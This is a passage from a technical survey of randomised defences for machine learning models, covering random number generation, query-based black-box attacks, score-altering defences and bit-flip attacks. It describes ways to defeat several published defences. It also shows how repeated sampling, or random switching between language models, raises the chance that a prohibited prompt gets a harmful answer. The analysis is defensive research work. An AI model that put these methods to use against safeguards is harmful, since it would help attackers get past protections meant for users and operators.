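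A mathematical guarantee can settle it for some defences. Pinot and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, derive one for input noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker's alteration has total size a (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the alteration can lower the probability of a right answer by at most

2Φ(a / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. An alteration half as large as σ can therefore cost at most 20 percentage points, and one as large as σ at most 38. The limit applies to every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker has to commit before the system draws the noise. An attacker who saw the noise first would face an ordinary fixed model, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

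The proof relies on the noise and the alteration affecting the same numbers, so it doesn't apply to noise in the weights. For noisy inputs, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a fixed set of noise draws, chosen once and used for every request, can very probably perform nearly as well as the randomised model. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. An operator able to run the model on that many noisy copies of each input could get similar protection without keeping a seed secret.

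## What hardware randomness contributes

Keeping the draw secret helps only if attackers can't work it out, because someone who can guess the seed is as dangerous as the attackers in Liu and Wei's tests who already knew it. Physical randomness can make the seed unguessable, but it adds little beyond that. Once a seed is long and secret, numbers computed from it are as hard to predict in practice as numbers taken directly from a physical process.

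### From noise to a draw

Five steps lead from a physical process to the parameters of a variant:

1. A *noise source* produces raw bits. A common choice is the ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a rate that thermal noise makes slightly irregular.
2. *Health tests* check that the source is still working.
3. *Conditioning* compresses many raw bits, which may be biased or related to one another, into fewer bits that are closer to ideal.
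4. A *generator*, a deterministic algorithm, expands these bits into as many as the system needs.
5. A *sampler* turns the generator's output into choices, such as which block to use or how much noise to add to each weight.

NIST's SP 800-90 standards cover the first four steps. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez, Barker and colleagues, 2018) sets the requirements for noise sources and their tests. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) specifies how to connect a source to a generator. The standard for generators themselves is older, and NIST was still revising it in April 2026, according to a conference notice, ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs) (N21b)* (2026). Chips often combine several of the steps. In the open chip design described in OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, for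 example, one hardware block tests and conditions the noise, then stores the result for other parts of the chip to collect.

A noise source needs testing because it can fail while still producing output. Kelsey's *Health tests in 90B* gives the example of oscillators that lock together, which removes the irregularity between them. A simple test checks for repeated outputs. If each eight-bit output contains at least five bits of entropy, no value appears more than once in 32 outputs on average. The chance that a run of five identical outputs starts at any given point should then be less than one in a million, so a chip that detects such a run can reasonably stop the source.

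Passing such tests doesn't prove that a source is unpredictable. The output of a good generator with a published seed would also pass, although anyone could predict it. An evaluator therefore has to examine how the source works as well as what it produces.

Barker and colleagues require 384 bits of entropy to start a generator with 256-bit security strength, so a source with five bits per output would have to supply 77 outputs. The operator can then take a new 256-bit seed from the generator for every request, or add fresh physical entropy each time.

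### Why a secret seed is enough

A generator's *security strength* measures how much computation an attacker would need to defeat it. Suppose someone receives a string of bits that came either from a generator of strength s or from an ideal random source, with equal probability. If they can do 2^w computations, Barker and colleagues expect their chance of identifying the origin to be at most

1/2 + 2^(w − s − 1) + ε

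where ε is no more than 2^−32. Pure guessing gives 1/2. Even 2^100 computations, which would take a billion machines about 40 years at a trillion computations a second each, add only 2^−157 to that if s is 256.

The same limit applies to attacks on a randomised model. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p when ideal random bits determine the draws, and with probability p′ when the bits come from the generator. Someone who wanted to identify a string of bits could use it to run the randomised model, attack the model, and answer "generator" if the attack succeeded and "ideal" if it failed. They would be right with probability

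½ × p′ + ½ × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (p′ − p)/2

This can't exceed the first limit, so, provided the whole test fits within 2^w computations,

p′ − p ≤ 2^(w − s) + 2ε

Replacing a 256-bit generator with physical randomness would change an attacker's probability of success by at most about one in two billion, even if the attacker could perform 2^100 computations. This difference is too small to notice. The magnetic switches of Bao and colleagues, which supply physical randomness, should therefore do no better than a sound generator with a secret seed.

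The limit assumes that nobody finds a shortcut through the cipher or hash function inside the generator. It also requires a cryptographic generator, which machine learning software often doesn't use. Python's default is the Mersenne Twister, and anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from it can work out its entire internal state. This would be harder for an attacker who sees only a model's answers, but a hardware seed doesn't remove the weakness.

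Simple hardware generators can be predictable. A linear-feedback shift register is a small circuit that combines its own earlier bits to produce new ones, and 2n consecutive output bits from an n-bit register are enough to calculate the rest. *Hardware Moving Target Defenses against Physical Attacks* (Koblah, Ganji and colleagues, 2022) overstates how unpredictable these registers are when it includes them among generators whose next state is practically impossible to predict.

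Physical entropy remains useful after the generator has started, in case its internal state leaks. With the generators in NIST's standards, an attacker who reads the current state can't reconstruct past draws but can calculate every future draw until the system adds fresh entropy. At a strength of 256 bits, this reseeding takes at least 256 bits of entropy, or 52 outputs from the source described above. Reseeding before every request would limit the damage from a single leak to one draw.

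### Guessable seeds and short lists

Suppose a server seeds its generator at start-up with the time in microseconds, and an attacker knows the start time to within about a second. There are about 2^20, or a million, possible seeds. For each seed, the attacker can generate the variant it would have produced for an earlier request and compare that variant's confidence scores with those the server returned. At Sardino's speed of about 10,000 networks a second, generating a million variants takes less than two minutes. Once the attacker finds the right seed, they can calculate every later draw, however complicated the variants are.

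With a 256-bit seed, the same search would take more than 10^51 years, even at a billion billion variants a second. Hardware entropy makes this difference, as would any other source of 256 secret, unpredictable bits.

Taking a new clock reading for every request is safer than taking one only at start-up, because finding an old seed no longer reveals later ones. But an attacker who can predict a request's arrival to within a millisecond has only a thousand candidate seeds, few enough to include them all in an averaging attack.

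A good seed also can't make up for a short list of variants. If the system chooses evenly among five models, an attacker guesses the right one a fifth of the time, whether the choice comes from thermal noise or a roll of a die. More generally, with n variants,

best chance of guessing the draw ≥ the larger of 1/n and the best chance of guessing the seed

The sampler can make the chosen model easier to guess, even when the random bits are perfect. Suppose it chooses among five models by reading three random bits as a number from 0 to 7, dividing by five and taking the remainder. Models 0, 1 and 2 each come up a quarter of the time, while models 3 and 4 each come up an eighth of the time. An attacker who guesses model 0 is right 25% of the time instead of 20%. Discarding the numbers 5, 6 and 7 and drawing again makes all five models equally likely.

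### How far a seed resembles a key

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) built a classifier around hidden random bits intended to "behave like a cryptographic key". Their design supports only part of that comparison.

The system consists of M classifiers that each answer +1 or −1. Before training each one, the system tosses a coin for every class to decide whether examples of that class should count as +1 or −1. One classifier might learn to separate stop signs and 30 speed limit signs from 50 and 80 speed limit signs, while another separates stop signs and 80 speed limit signs from the other two. Each class gets a secret codeword, the list of M answers that its examples should produce.

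To classify an image, the system runs all M classifiers and finds the class whose codeword is closest to their answers. It declines to answer if more than a small share r of the answers differ from that codeword. Two codewords differ in about half their positions on average, so an attacker has to change the answers of many classifiers without knowing which groups of classes each one separates.

Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's success, but it depends on how well attacks transfer. Take one classifier that puts the true class and the attacker's chosen wrong class on opposite sides, with the other classes assigned at random. Let δ be the chance that the best possible alteration fails to change its answer. For an attacker who chooses all their test queries in advance, the chance of fooling the whole system is then less than

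exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

as long as δ/2 is greater than r. The table applies this to ten classes, 200 classifiers and an r of 5%. The secret is 2,000 random bits in every row.

| Chance δ that the best alteration fails against one classifier | Limit on the attacker's success |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 9 million |
| 20% | 37% |
| 10% | No guarantee |

Nobody could guess the 2,000 bits, but that only helps if alterations often fail when the attacker doesn't know the bits. Shi and colleagues assume this rather than prove it, and support it with transfer tests on CIFAR-10. They also draw the bits once, before training, so changing them for every request would mean retraining every classifier.

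Decrypting a message with a cipher key that is wrong by a single bit produces gibberish, so an attacker gains nothing from being nearly right. Cipher designers can arrange this because each key can scramble a message in a completely different way. The variants of a model, however, have to agree on almost all ordinary inputs, and whatever they share to do so may also let an attack built on one variant succeed against another.

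### When the source fails or leaks

Programs can use a processor instruction called RDSEED to request random bits intended for seeding. The processor sets a flag to 1 if it has supplied a value and to 0 if the program should try again.

In October 2025, AMD disclosed that its Zen 5 processors, which include server models, could return zero too often while setting the flag to 1. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. AMD rated its severity 7.2 out of 10 and released fixes over the following months. In the meantime, programs could use the 64-bit form or treat every zero as a failed attempt.

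AMD does not say how often the false zeros occurred. Suppose that one 32-bit call in ten returned a false zero, independently of the others, and that a program built each 256-bit seed from eight calls. Most seeds would still contain at least seven good values, or 224 bits, which is far too many to guess. The chance that all eight calls for a seed would return false zeros is one in 100 million.

The faults may come in clusters. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-44990 · Amd · Ryzen 9000 +5* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, heavy memory use while programs were requesting random numbers reliably triggered the fault. A busy server running a large model could easily create those conditions. If all eight calls failed together, the attacker could try a seed of zero. Combining RDSEED with other entropy sources, as operating systems commonly do, protects against this.

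CrossTalk, an attack that researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam disclosed in 2020, let a program on one processor core read random numbers intended for a program on another. Many Intel processors passed the results of RDSEED and a related instruction, RDRAND, through a buffer that all their cores shared. No statistical test of the numbers' quality would have revealed the problem, because they were still random. Intel's fix made the instructions slower.

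Someone with physical access to a chip can also interfere with the noise source. Koblah and colleagues point out that designers of moving-target defences usually assume that randomness is reliable, although an attacker can change a chip's voltage, temperature or clock speed. Health tests catch some of this interference. Barker and colleagues require the random bit generator to stop if every entropy source it relies on reports a failure. A model server that followed this rule would stop answering, so an attacker could shut down the service by disturbing the chip. If it switched to a fixed model instead, the same interference would disable the defence.

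### Good bits and a bad sampler

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked the later steps, between the generator and the finished noise. Their target was *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the results to calculate how large an alteration would have to be before it could change the answer. This distance, the certified radius, is

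R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ in Pinot and colleagues' guarantee. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32. If faulty noise made them look like 99% and 1%, the calculated radius would be 0.58, and the system would claim protection that it didn't have.

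The noise came from NumPy, a standard Python library, which makes each Gaussian number from 64 random bits. Eight bits choose a band of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 choose a position within the band. Dahiya and colleagues altered the generator's code to change some of these bits. They then certified 500 images from CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows three of their attacks. The last column gives the number of million-bit sequences that passed a test comparing the number of ones and zeros. A sound generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000.

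| Change to the noise | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images whose radius more than doubled | Sequences that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All negative numbers made positive | 81 times | 18% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Some negative numbers made positive | 18 times | 5% | 299 of 1,000 |
| Some numbers moved towards zero | 6 times | 4% | 309 of 1,000 |

The attack behind the paper's headline figure of 81 times is easy to detect with a million bits. The two subtler attacks could be detected only in sequences longer than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's guidance for the tests that caught them allows sequences as short as 100 bits. The last attack in the table also passed a test of whether 5,000 of the finished numbers followed a bell curve. None of the three attacks changed the classifier's accuracy enough to raise suspicion.

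Physical randomness would not have prevented any of this, because the same code could have altered even perfectly random bits. The attacker must be able to change the software that supplies the noise, but Dahiya and colleagues cite a precedent. The US National Security Agency pushed for a standard to include a generator with a suspected backdoor, and the security company RSA made that generator the default in one of its libraries.

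Samplers can also go wrong by accident. Dahiya and colleagues describe Mironov's 2012 discovery that the way computers round numbers made textbook code for adding noise to private data produce the wrong distribution, which broke the privacy guarantee.

They argue that cryptography mainly needs numbers to be unpredictable, while machine learning needs them to follow the right distribution. Per-request randomisation needs both. In the toy network, if a faulty sampler always picked variant A, the attacker would no longer have to guess. Routine monitoring would miss the fault because accuracy on ordinary signs would not change. An operator should therefore check how often each variant is chosen, as well as test the random bits used to choose it.

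### Using the noise directly

A system could let physical noise disturb the model's calculations instead of using the generator and sampler. There would then be no seed to steal, and producing the noise might require no extra resources. One method is *undervolting*, which means running a processor below its normal voltage so that some operations don't finish in time and give wrong results.

*Faults That Fortify* measured these errors on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card by repeating a multiplication a billion times at normal voltage and at the lowest stable setting. Nearly all the errors changed a number's digits rather than its overall scale, and they mostly affected the less significant digits. An error in the last binary digit of a 32-bit number changes it by at most about one part in eight million. Such an error would move the toy network's score of 0.3 by less than 0.0000001, which could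 undo an adversarial example only if it had barely crossed the boundary.

A trained model was almost exactly as accurate at the lower voltage as at the normal one, so the researchers undervolted only during training, where small errors can build up over millions of steps. Models trained this way resisted attacks better, although the gain was smaller for the largest network. Training also used 34% to 39% less power.

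*Faults That Fortify* acknowledges that undervolting did disturb a model's answers in earlier work on other hardware, namely ordinary processors and reprogrammable chips. *Stochastic-HMDs* relied on this effect for its malware detector. But according to *Faults That Fortify*, defences that use such errors while answering requests have typically simulated them in software, so their results may not carry over to a real undervolted chip.

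The amount of noise is also hard to control. In the approximate formula that *Faults That Fortify* uses, the probability of an error is

e^(−β(V − V_min))

where V is the voltage, V_min is the lowest stable voltage and β depends on the hardware. Each equal step down in voltage multiplies the error rate by the same factor, so a small drift can change the noise considerably. An attacker who can adjust the voltage could reduce the noise or increase it until the model fails. A generator allows the operator to set the exact amount of noise and, by keeping the seed, to repeat a draw later.

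Analogue chips can produce larger disturbances. They typically store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, apply the inputs as voltages and add up the resulting currents. Writing a weight leaves a small error that differs between chips but may stay the same for many requests. Reading a weight adds new noise each time, so only this noise randomises the model afresh for every request. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* found that noise in these chips made attacks harder.

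An analogue chip isn't necessarily safer than a digital one with simulated noise. If a digital system uses a sound random number generator to reproduce the same distribution of noise, the limit on p′ − p applies, and attacks should succeed about equally often against both. An attacker with a similar analogue chip could measure its noise and run the averaging attack. The analogue chip's advantage would be that it produces the noise as a by-product of the calculation, whereas a digital system has to generate a random number for every weight it disturbs.

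## Attackers who can send many requests

An attacker who can send a model thousands of requests can use the responses to learn which changes to an input bring it closer to a wrong answer. Drawing a new model for every request slows this learning. But it also gives the attacker a new chance of success each time they send the same input, so they can pick one promising input and repeat it until it works.

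### Comparing answers to nearby inputs

Let f(x) be the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. The attacker wants to bring this gap below zero. If the service returns scores, they can move the input a small distance μ in some direction u and estimate the slope from two answers:

slope ≈ ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

This is called a finite difference. Some attacks average such estimates over many random directions and then change the input in the direction that reduces the gap. The *Square attack*, one of the most effective, needs only the sign of the difference, because it changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the gap shrinks.

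Suppose that drawing a new model adds an error with standard deviation s to the gap, independently for each request. The difference between two answers then has an error of s√2. If the attacker sends each of the two inputs k times and averages the answers, the error in the slope is

(s/μ) × √(2/k)

The comparison now takes 2k requests instead of two, so halving the error costs four times as many requests.

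In the toy network, noise of 0.01 on all six weights makes the score at (0.6, 0.5) vary by about 0.014 between requests. Lowering x1 by 0.001 reduces the true score by 0.003, but the measured difference between one answer at each point has an error of about 0.019. The score therefore appears to rise 44% of the time. Averaging 100 answers at each point cuts that to 6% but takes 200 requests.

A step of 0.01 gives the same 6% with two requests, because it makes the true difference ten times as large. Larger steps don't reduce accuracy in the toy network, because its score changes at a constant rate in this region. In a real network the slope varies from place to place, so a longer step measures it less accurately.

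The attacker has this difficulty only because the model changes between the two requests. If the same draw were used for both, its errors would shift both scores by nearly the same amount and almost cancel in the difference between them. In the toy network, the remaining error would be about 0.00003, compared with a true difference of 0.003. Keeping a fixed draw secret therefore gives almost no protection against this kind of search.

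### Noise in the input and inside the network

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise to every incoming image and leaves the model unchanged. They showed that its strength depends on the ratio of the noise to the attacker's step size. When both were 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates slopes, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Attackers can't keep lengthening their steps, however. On ImageNet, lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

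Qin and colleagues also let the attacker average ten answers at a time within a fixed budget of 10,000 requests. On CIFAR-10, averaging cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. It barely helped the NES attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly hurt it on ImageNet, probably because it used up requests that the attack needed for further steps. Their conclusion that averaging has a limited effect seems too optimistic, since an attacker can choose the Square attack, and averaging eliminated more than half of its failures.

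Noise helped more when the network was adversarially trained. In one large CIFAR-10 network, noise raised the Square attack's failure rate from 2% to 11.6% with ordinary training and from 49.9% to 73.0% with adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three percentage points in each case.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the outputs of units inside the network instead. This is closer to drawing new parameters, because adding a random number to a unit's output has the same effect as giving the unit a new constant term for that request. The defence works with any trained model without retraining.

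According to their analysis, the chance of misleading the attacker also depends on how sensitive the gap is to the hidden layer compared with the input. This relative sensitivity increased when they moved images one step towards a wrong answer. The defence may therefore become more effective as an attack proceeds, although the benefit levels off as the noise grows.

Noise can also disrupt attackers who see only labels. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that these attackers search close to the boundary between two labels, where even a little noise can change the label returned. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, a label-only attack that follows the boundary failed against a network with noise in all its layers, because the boundary moved with every request.

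### Changing only the scores

Several recent defences leave the model's calculations alone and alter the scores it reports. The table compares them with the two kinds of noise.

| Defence | What it changes | New randomness for each request | Can the label change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise defence | Input | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised feature defence | Outputs of hidden units | Yes | Yes |
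| Random logit scaling | Reported scores | Yes | No |
| Dashed Line Defense | Reported scores | No | No |
| Gradient confusion | Reported scores | No | No |

Only the randomised feature defence randomises anything inside the model. The three defences that alter reported scores always keep the original label, so they don't reduce accuracy, but they do nothing against a label-only attack.

*Random logit scaling* multiplies all the model's raw scores, or logits, by one random number m, which it draws for each request. If the model gives two classes probabilities p₁ and p₂, the service reports probabilities whose ratio is

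(p₁ / p₂)^m

If the model assigns an image a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, the returned probability of cat is 55% when m is 0.5 and 98% when m is 10. An attacker who compares two answers therefore sees large changes caused by m rather than by the image.

*Random Logit Scaling* tested this on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10,000 requests per image. The Square attack succeeded 43% of the time when m ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, compared with 71% against noise in the hidden layers and 79% against the stronger of two levels of input noise. The next table shows how the attack's success rate changed when the attacker averaged k answers.

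| Defence | k = 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input noise | 57% | 67% | 74% | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| Noise in hidden layers | 59% | 67% | 72% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Random logit scaling | 36% | 41% | 43% | 76% | 70% | 73% |

The rates for k = 1 are lower than in the main test because the attack could take only 1,000 steps. The paper's main text stops at k = 10, where random logit scaling still looks strong, and an appendix gives the results for larger k. The two groups of tests used different images, so averaging may not account for the whole jump between 10 and 25. Even so, an attacker willing to average gets past all three defences most of the time.

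An attacker may not need averaging against random logit scaling. Multiplying every raw score by m multiplies every gap between scores by m, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. If the top three classes have raw scores of 4, 3 and 0, the gap between first and second is a quarter of the gap between first and third, whatever m is. An attacker can read this ratio from a single answer and alter the image to push the ratio towards zero, which brings the image to the boundary. This works only if the service reports precise scores for at least three classes. *Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the attacker receives the scaled raw scores, but its adaptive tests use only averaging.

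An operator can avoid averaging attacks by always giving the same misleading answer to the same input. An earlier defence of this kind, AAA, distorts the scores so that over some ranges an attacker's progress looks like a setback. *Random Logit Scaling* reports a way around AAA, which is to reverse the search direction after ten failed steps in a row. This raised the Square attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

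Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried to close this loophole by making the reported gap jump between two lines. Let L be the true gap and b the result of rounding L down to a multiple of τ. The service reports one of

upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower line: b + hτ − h(L − b)

The line used depends on which of many narrow bands L falls in. In the tests, τ was 6 and h was 0.3. Suppose an attacker's image has a true gap of 3 and the service reports 3.9, from the upper line. The attacker finds a change that reduces the true gap to 2, where the lower line applies, and sees 1.2. If the attacker then reduced the gap to 1, the service would report either 2.5 or 1.5. Both look worse than 1.2, so the attacker rejects the improvement and gets stuck.

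Under the Square attack, a large ImageNet network kept 1.6% accuracy without a defence and 72.3% with this defence. The best of four attack tactics, which sometimes accepts changes that look worse, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. However, the same tactic reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, so it is a poor attack in general and a weak test of the defence.

The formulas suggest a much better attack. For gaps between 0 and 6, the upper line gives reports of at least 1.8 and the lower line gives reports of at most 1.8. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which line applies and solve for the true gap. For example, a report of 1.2 comes from the lower line, so the true gap is (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.3 = 2. Fu, Guo and Luo assume that the attacker can't tell the lines apart, so neither their proofs nor their experiments cover this attack.

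They also considered picking the line at random for each request, but rejected the idea because an attacker could repeat an input until both values appeared. When the lines are equally likely, this takes three requests on average, not the five they stated, because each request after the first has an even chance of revealing the other value.

Gradient confusion uses the model's own gradients to find altered scores whose slope points as far as possible from the true slope, within a limit on the total change. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), this cut the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 31% when the attack was limited to 1,000 requests.

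The reason this defence works is less clear. In the paper's traces of ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading direction differed from the true one by 25° to 28° on average. By the paper's theorem, an angle of 28° would mislead a search with small random steps in about one comparison out of six, which should slow the attack rather than stop it. The altered scores may also change abruptly between nearby inputs, which would confuse the attacker much as noise would.

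The adaptive tests add little. On one ImageNet model, the plain Square attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 24% when it averaged ten answers and 30% when it reversed direction. Averaging ten identical answers only wastes nine requests, so these results don't show how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it.

### Copying a model from noisy answers

The same arithmetic applies to someone who wants to copy the model. In the toy network, the score rises by 3 for each unit of x1 near the original sign. When the weights are noisy, comparing two inputs 0.1 apart in x1 gives this slope to within about 0.19. Averaging a hundred such comparisons reduces the error to about 0.019, which is less than 1% of the slope.

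This average describes the base network, since the noise in the weights cancels out. Per-request noise therefore hides the exact weights used for each request, which are useless afterwards, but the attacker can still estimate the base model that stays in use. Recovering every weight of a large network is far harder than this example suggests, but averaging still reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of requests.

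Copying the model's behaviour is easier because the attacker doesn't need to repeat any inputs. Training a new model on answers to many different inputs already averages out independent errors. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the majority of three answers is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The copy might even be more accurate than a typical variant, because it learns what most variants agree on.

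Averaging does not remove a distortion that is the same every time, so a copier who relied on scores from gradient confusion would learn the wrong confidence levels, though the labels would still be right. Random variation hardly hinders someone copying a language model, since they want many varied answers.

### Sending one input until it works

Suppose a randomised model has probability p of answering correctly on a particular adversarial example. If the attacker sends it N times and the draws are independent, the chance that every answer is correct is

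p^N

If each random draw of the model has a 95% chance of answering a request correctly, a hundred draws will all answer the same request correctly only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). A model that kept a single draw would still have a 95% chance of answering correctly every time. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness of randomised models the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

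The table shows the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

How much an attacker gains by repeating a request depends on how the errors are distributed. A robust accuracy of 95% could mean that every adversarial example succeeds 5% of the time, so an attacker can defeat the defence by resending the same one. It could also mean that one example in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, and then repetition doesn't help. Published tests usually report only the average over all examples, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

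Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into groups of n, each of which produced one vote. They compared this with a version that uses the same noise for every request. The randomised version was less robust against repeated attempts for every n they tried, including 100, the number the defence's developers used. They describe no adversarial changes to the images, so repetition alone seems to have caused the extra errors.

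Voting makes answers more stable but leaves borderline images vulnerable to repeated requests. If 60% of an image's noisy copies give the right answer, a vote of 100 copies is right about 97% of the time. An attacker who sends that image 100 times, with a new vote each time, has about a 94% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Some evaluations define success in a way that ignores repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's average answer. An example that fools one in ten random draws of the model would count as a failure, although an attacker who could send it 44 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

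Repeated attempts can also make a secret seed less useful. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was 59.3% when the seed was secret and 23.7% when the attacker knew it. If each attacked image had the same 59.3% chance of being classified correctly, three attempts would bring accuracy down to 21%, and keeping the seed secret would no longer help. If instead 59.3% of the images were always classified correctly, further attempts would not lower accuracy. Rashid and Such's resubmission tests on StratDef suggest that the real distribution is probably between these two cases.

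All this applies only if one wrong answer is enough for the attacker, as it often is when the goal is to get a malicious program past a filter. But a car that sees the same sign in many frames can combine the answers instead of acting on each one. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of error, a majority of 25 frames will be wrong about once in 28 billion cases. If the attack succeeds on most draws, however, combining frames makes the wrong answer almost certain.

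### Deriving the seed from the input

One way to stop resubmission is to compute the seed from the input:

seed = H(key, input)

where H is a keyed hash function, which scrambles the input in a way that nobody can predict without the secret key. The same input then always gets the same draw, so sending it again is pointless. A different input gets a draw that looks unrelated. This keeps the draw secret while removing the benefit of repetition, and the operator no longer needs new physical randomness for each request once the key exists.

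The weakness is that an attacker can easily change the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. Changing any two of them by one level each gives up to about 19 million images that look identical to a person, and each image gets its own draw. If the changes barely affect the model's answer, the attacker is effectively resubmitting one image. Repeated photographs of the same sign also get separate draws, because no two are exactly alike.

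The operator could round the image before hashing it, so that similar images share a seed, but an attacker could still get a new seed by changing one number slightly. Suppose the system rounds each of the image's 3,072 numbers down to a multiple of 16. If the values are evenly spread, about an eighth of them, or 384, are next to a rounding boundary. The attacker would only have to move one of those across its boundary, a change of one level, to get a new seed.

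Even a rounding scheme with no such gaps would remove most of the protection against attackers who search by comparing answers. To stop resubmission, the scheme has to make nearby inputs share a draw, and in the toy network, sharing a draw reduced the error in the attacker's comparison from 0.019 to 0.00003. No choice of hash function avoids this trade-off, because resubmission and comparison both involve sending a series of nearly identical inputs.

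Adding the user's account to the hash would give each customer a different set of variants, so one customer's successful example might not work for another. This change would do little against an attacker with thousands of accounts.

The operator can also look for suspicious series of similar requests and block them. This could hinder both searching and resubmission, and it doesn't require a randomised model. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can respond by spreading requests over a long period, which forces the operator to store and search a long history of requests.

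### Repeated attempts at a language model

A language model generates its answer one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from those it assigns a high probability. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Here r in f(x; r) stands for the random choices of pieces.

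If a prohibited prompt gets through 0.1% of the time, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Across many prompts, the success rate usually grows more slowly than it would if every prompt had the same chance of getting through, because the easy prompts succeed early and leave the hard ones. If half the prompts get through 1% of the time and the other half 0.001%, the attacker succeeds on about 50% of prompts after 1,000 attempts at each, and on about 82% after 100,000.

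Randomly switching between language models, or between decoding settings such as the temperature, adds another random choice to those the model already makes when generating text. A prompt designed for one model or setting may fail on another, which could hinder an attacker who gets only one attempt or who refines a prompt by comparing answers.

An attacker who can send many requests will eventually reach the weakest model. Suppose a service has three models that give a harmful answer to a certain prompt 0.1%, 0.1% and 5% of the time.

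| How the service uses the models | Attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Always the same strong model | 10% |
| One model, chosen at random once and then kept | 39% |
| A new random choice for every request | 83% |

On average, a single attempt is equally likely to succeed under the last two arrangements, but switching is worse for the operator because it gives every attacker repeated chances at the weak model. Varying the temperature has the same drawback if some settings make harmful answers more likely.

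A service is much harder to beat if it runs several models on each request and refuses when any of them refuses. With three models whose errors were independent, all three would comply about once in 20 million attempts. In practice, a prompt that gets past one model is more likely to get past another, so all three would comply more often than that. The service would also need three times the computation and would refuse more harmless requests. If each model wrongly refused 1% of them, the combination could refuse up to 3%.

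Deriving the random choices from the prompt would help even less than it does with images. An attacker can add a space, change a word or rephrase the whole request, and can write a program that tries thousands of these variations and checks which ones get a compliant answer. To treat all rephrasings as the same input, the operator would need a system that reliably recognises that they ask for the same thing, and such a system could refuse the request instead.

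## Randomisation against attacks on the machine

Against attackers who damage or copy a model through the computer that runs it, an operator can use output-preserving randomisation, which rearranges the model without changing its answers. The simplest version swaps two units together with their incoming and outgoing weights. In the toy network, this gives

h1 = max(0, 2·x2 − x1)

h2 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

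score = h2 − h1

The six multipliers now occupy different places in memory:

| Order | First unit (x1, x2) | Second unit (x1, x2) | Score (h1, h2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Swapped | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |

The original sign at (0.6, 0.5) still scores 0.3 and the altered sign at (0.54, 0.56) still scores −0.06, so swapping does nothing against adversarial examples.

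Changing the order of the weights in memory can stop an attacker who needs to know where a particular weight is. If the attacker reverses the sign of the fifth number in memory, the original road sign's score becomes −1.1 in the original order, and the answer changes to "speed limit". In the swapped order, the score becomes 1.1 and the answer is still "stop". The protection is incomplete, though, because reversing the sign of the first number produces "speed limit" in either order.

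A layer with 64 units has more than 10^89 possible orders. But an attacker who wants to hit one particular unit only has to guess its position, and any guess will be right one time in 64.

### Faults on shared chips

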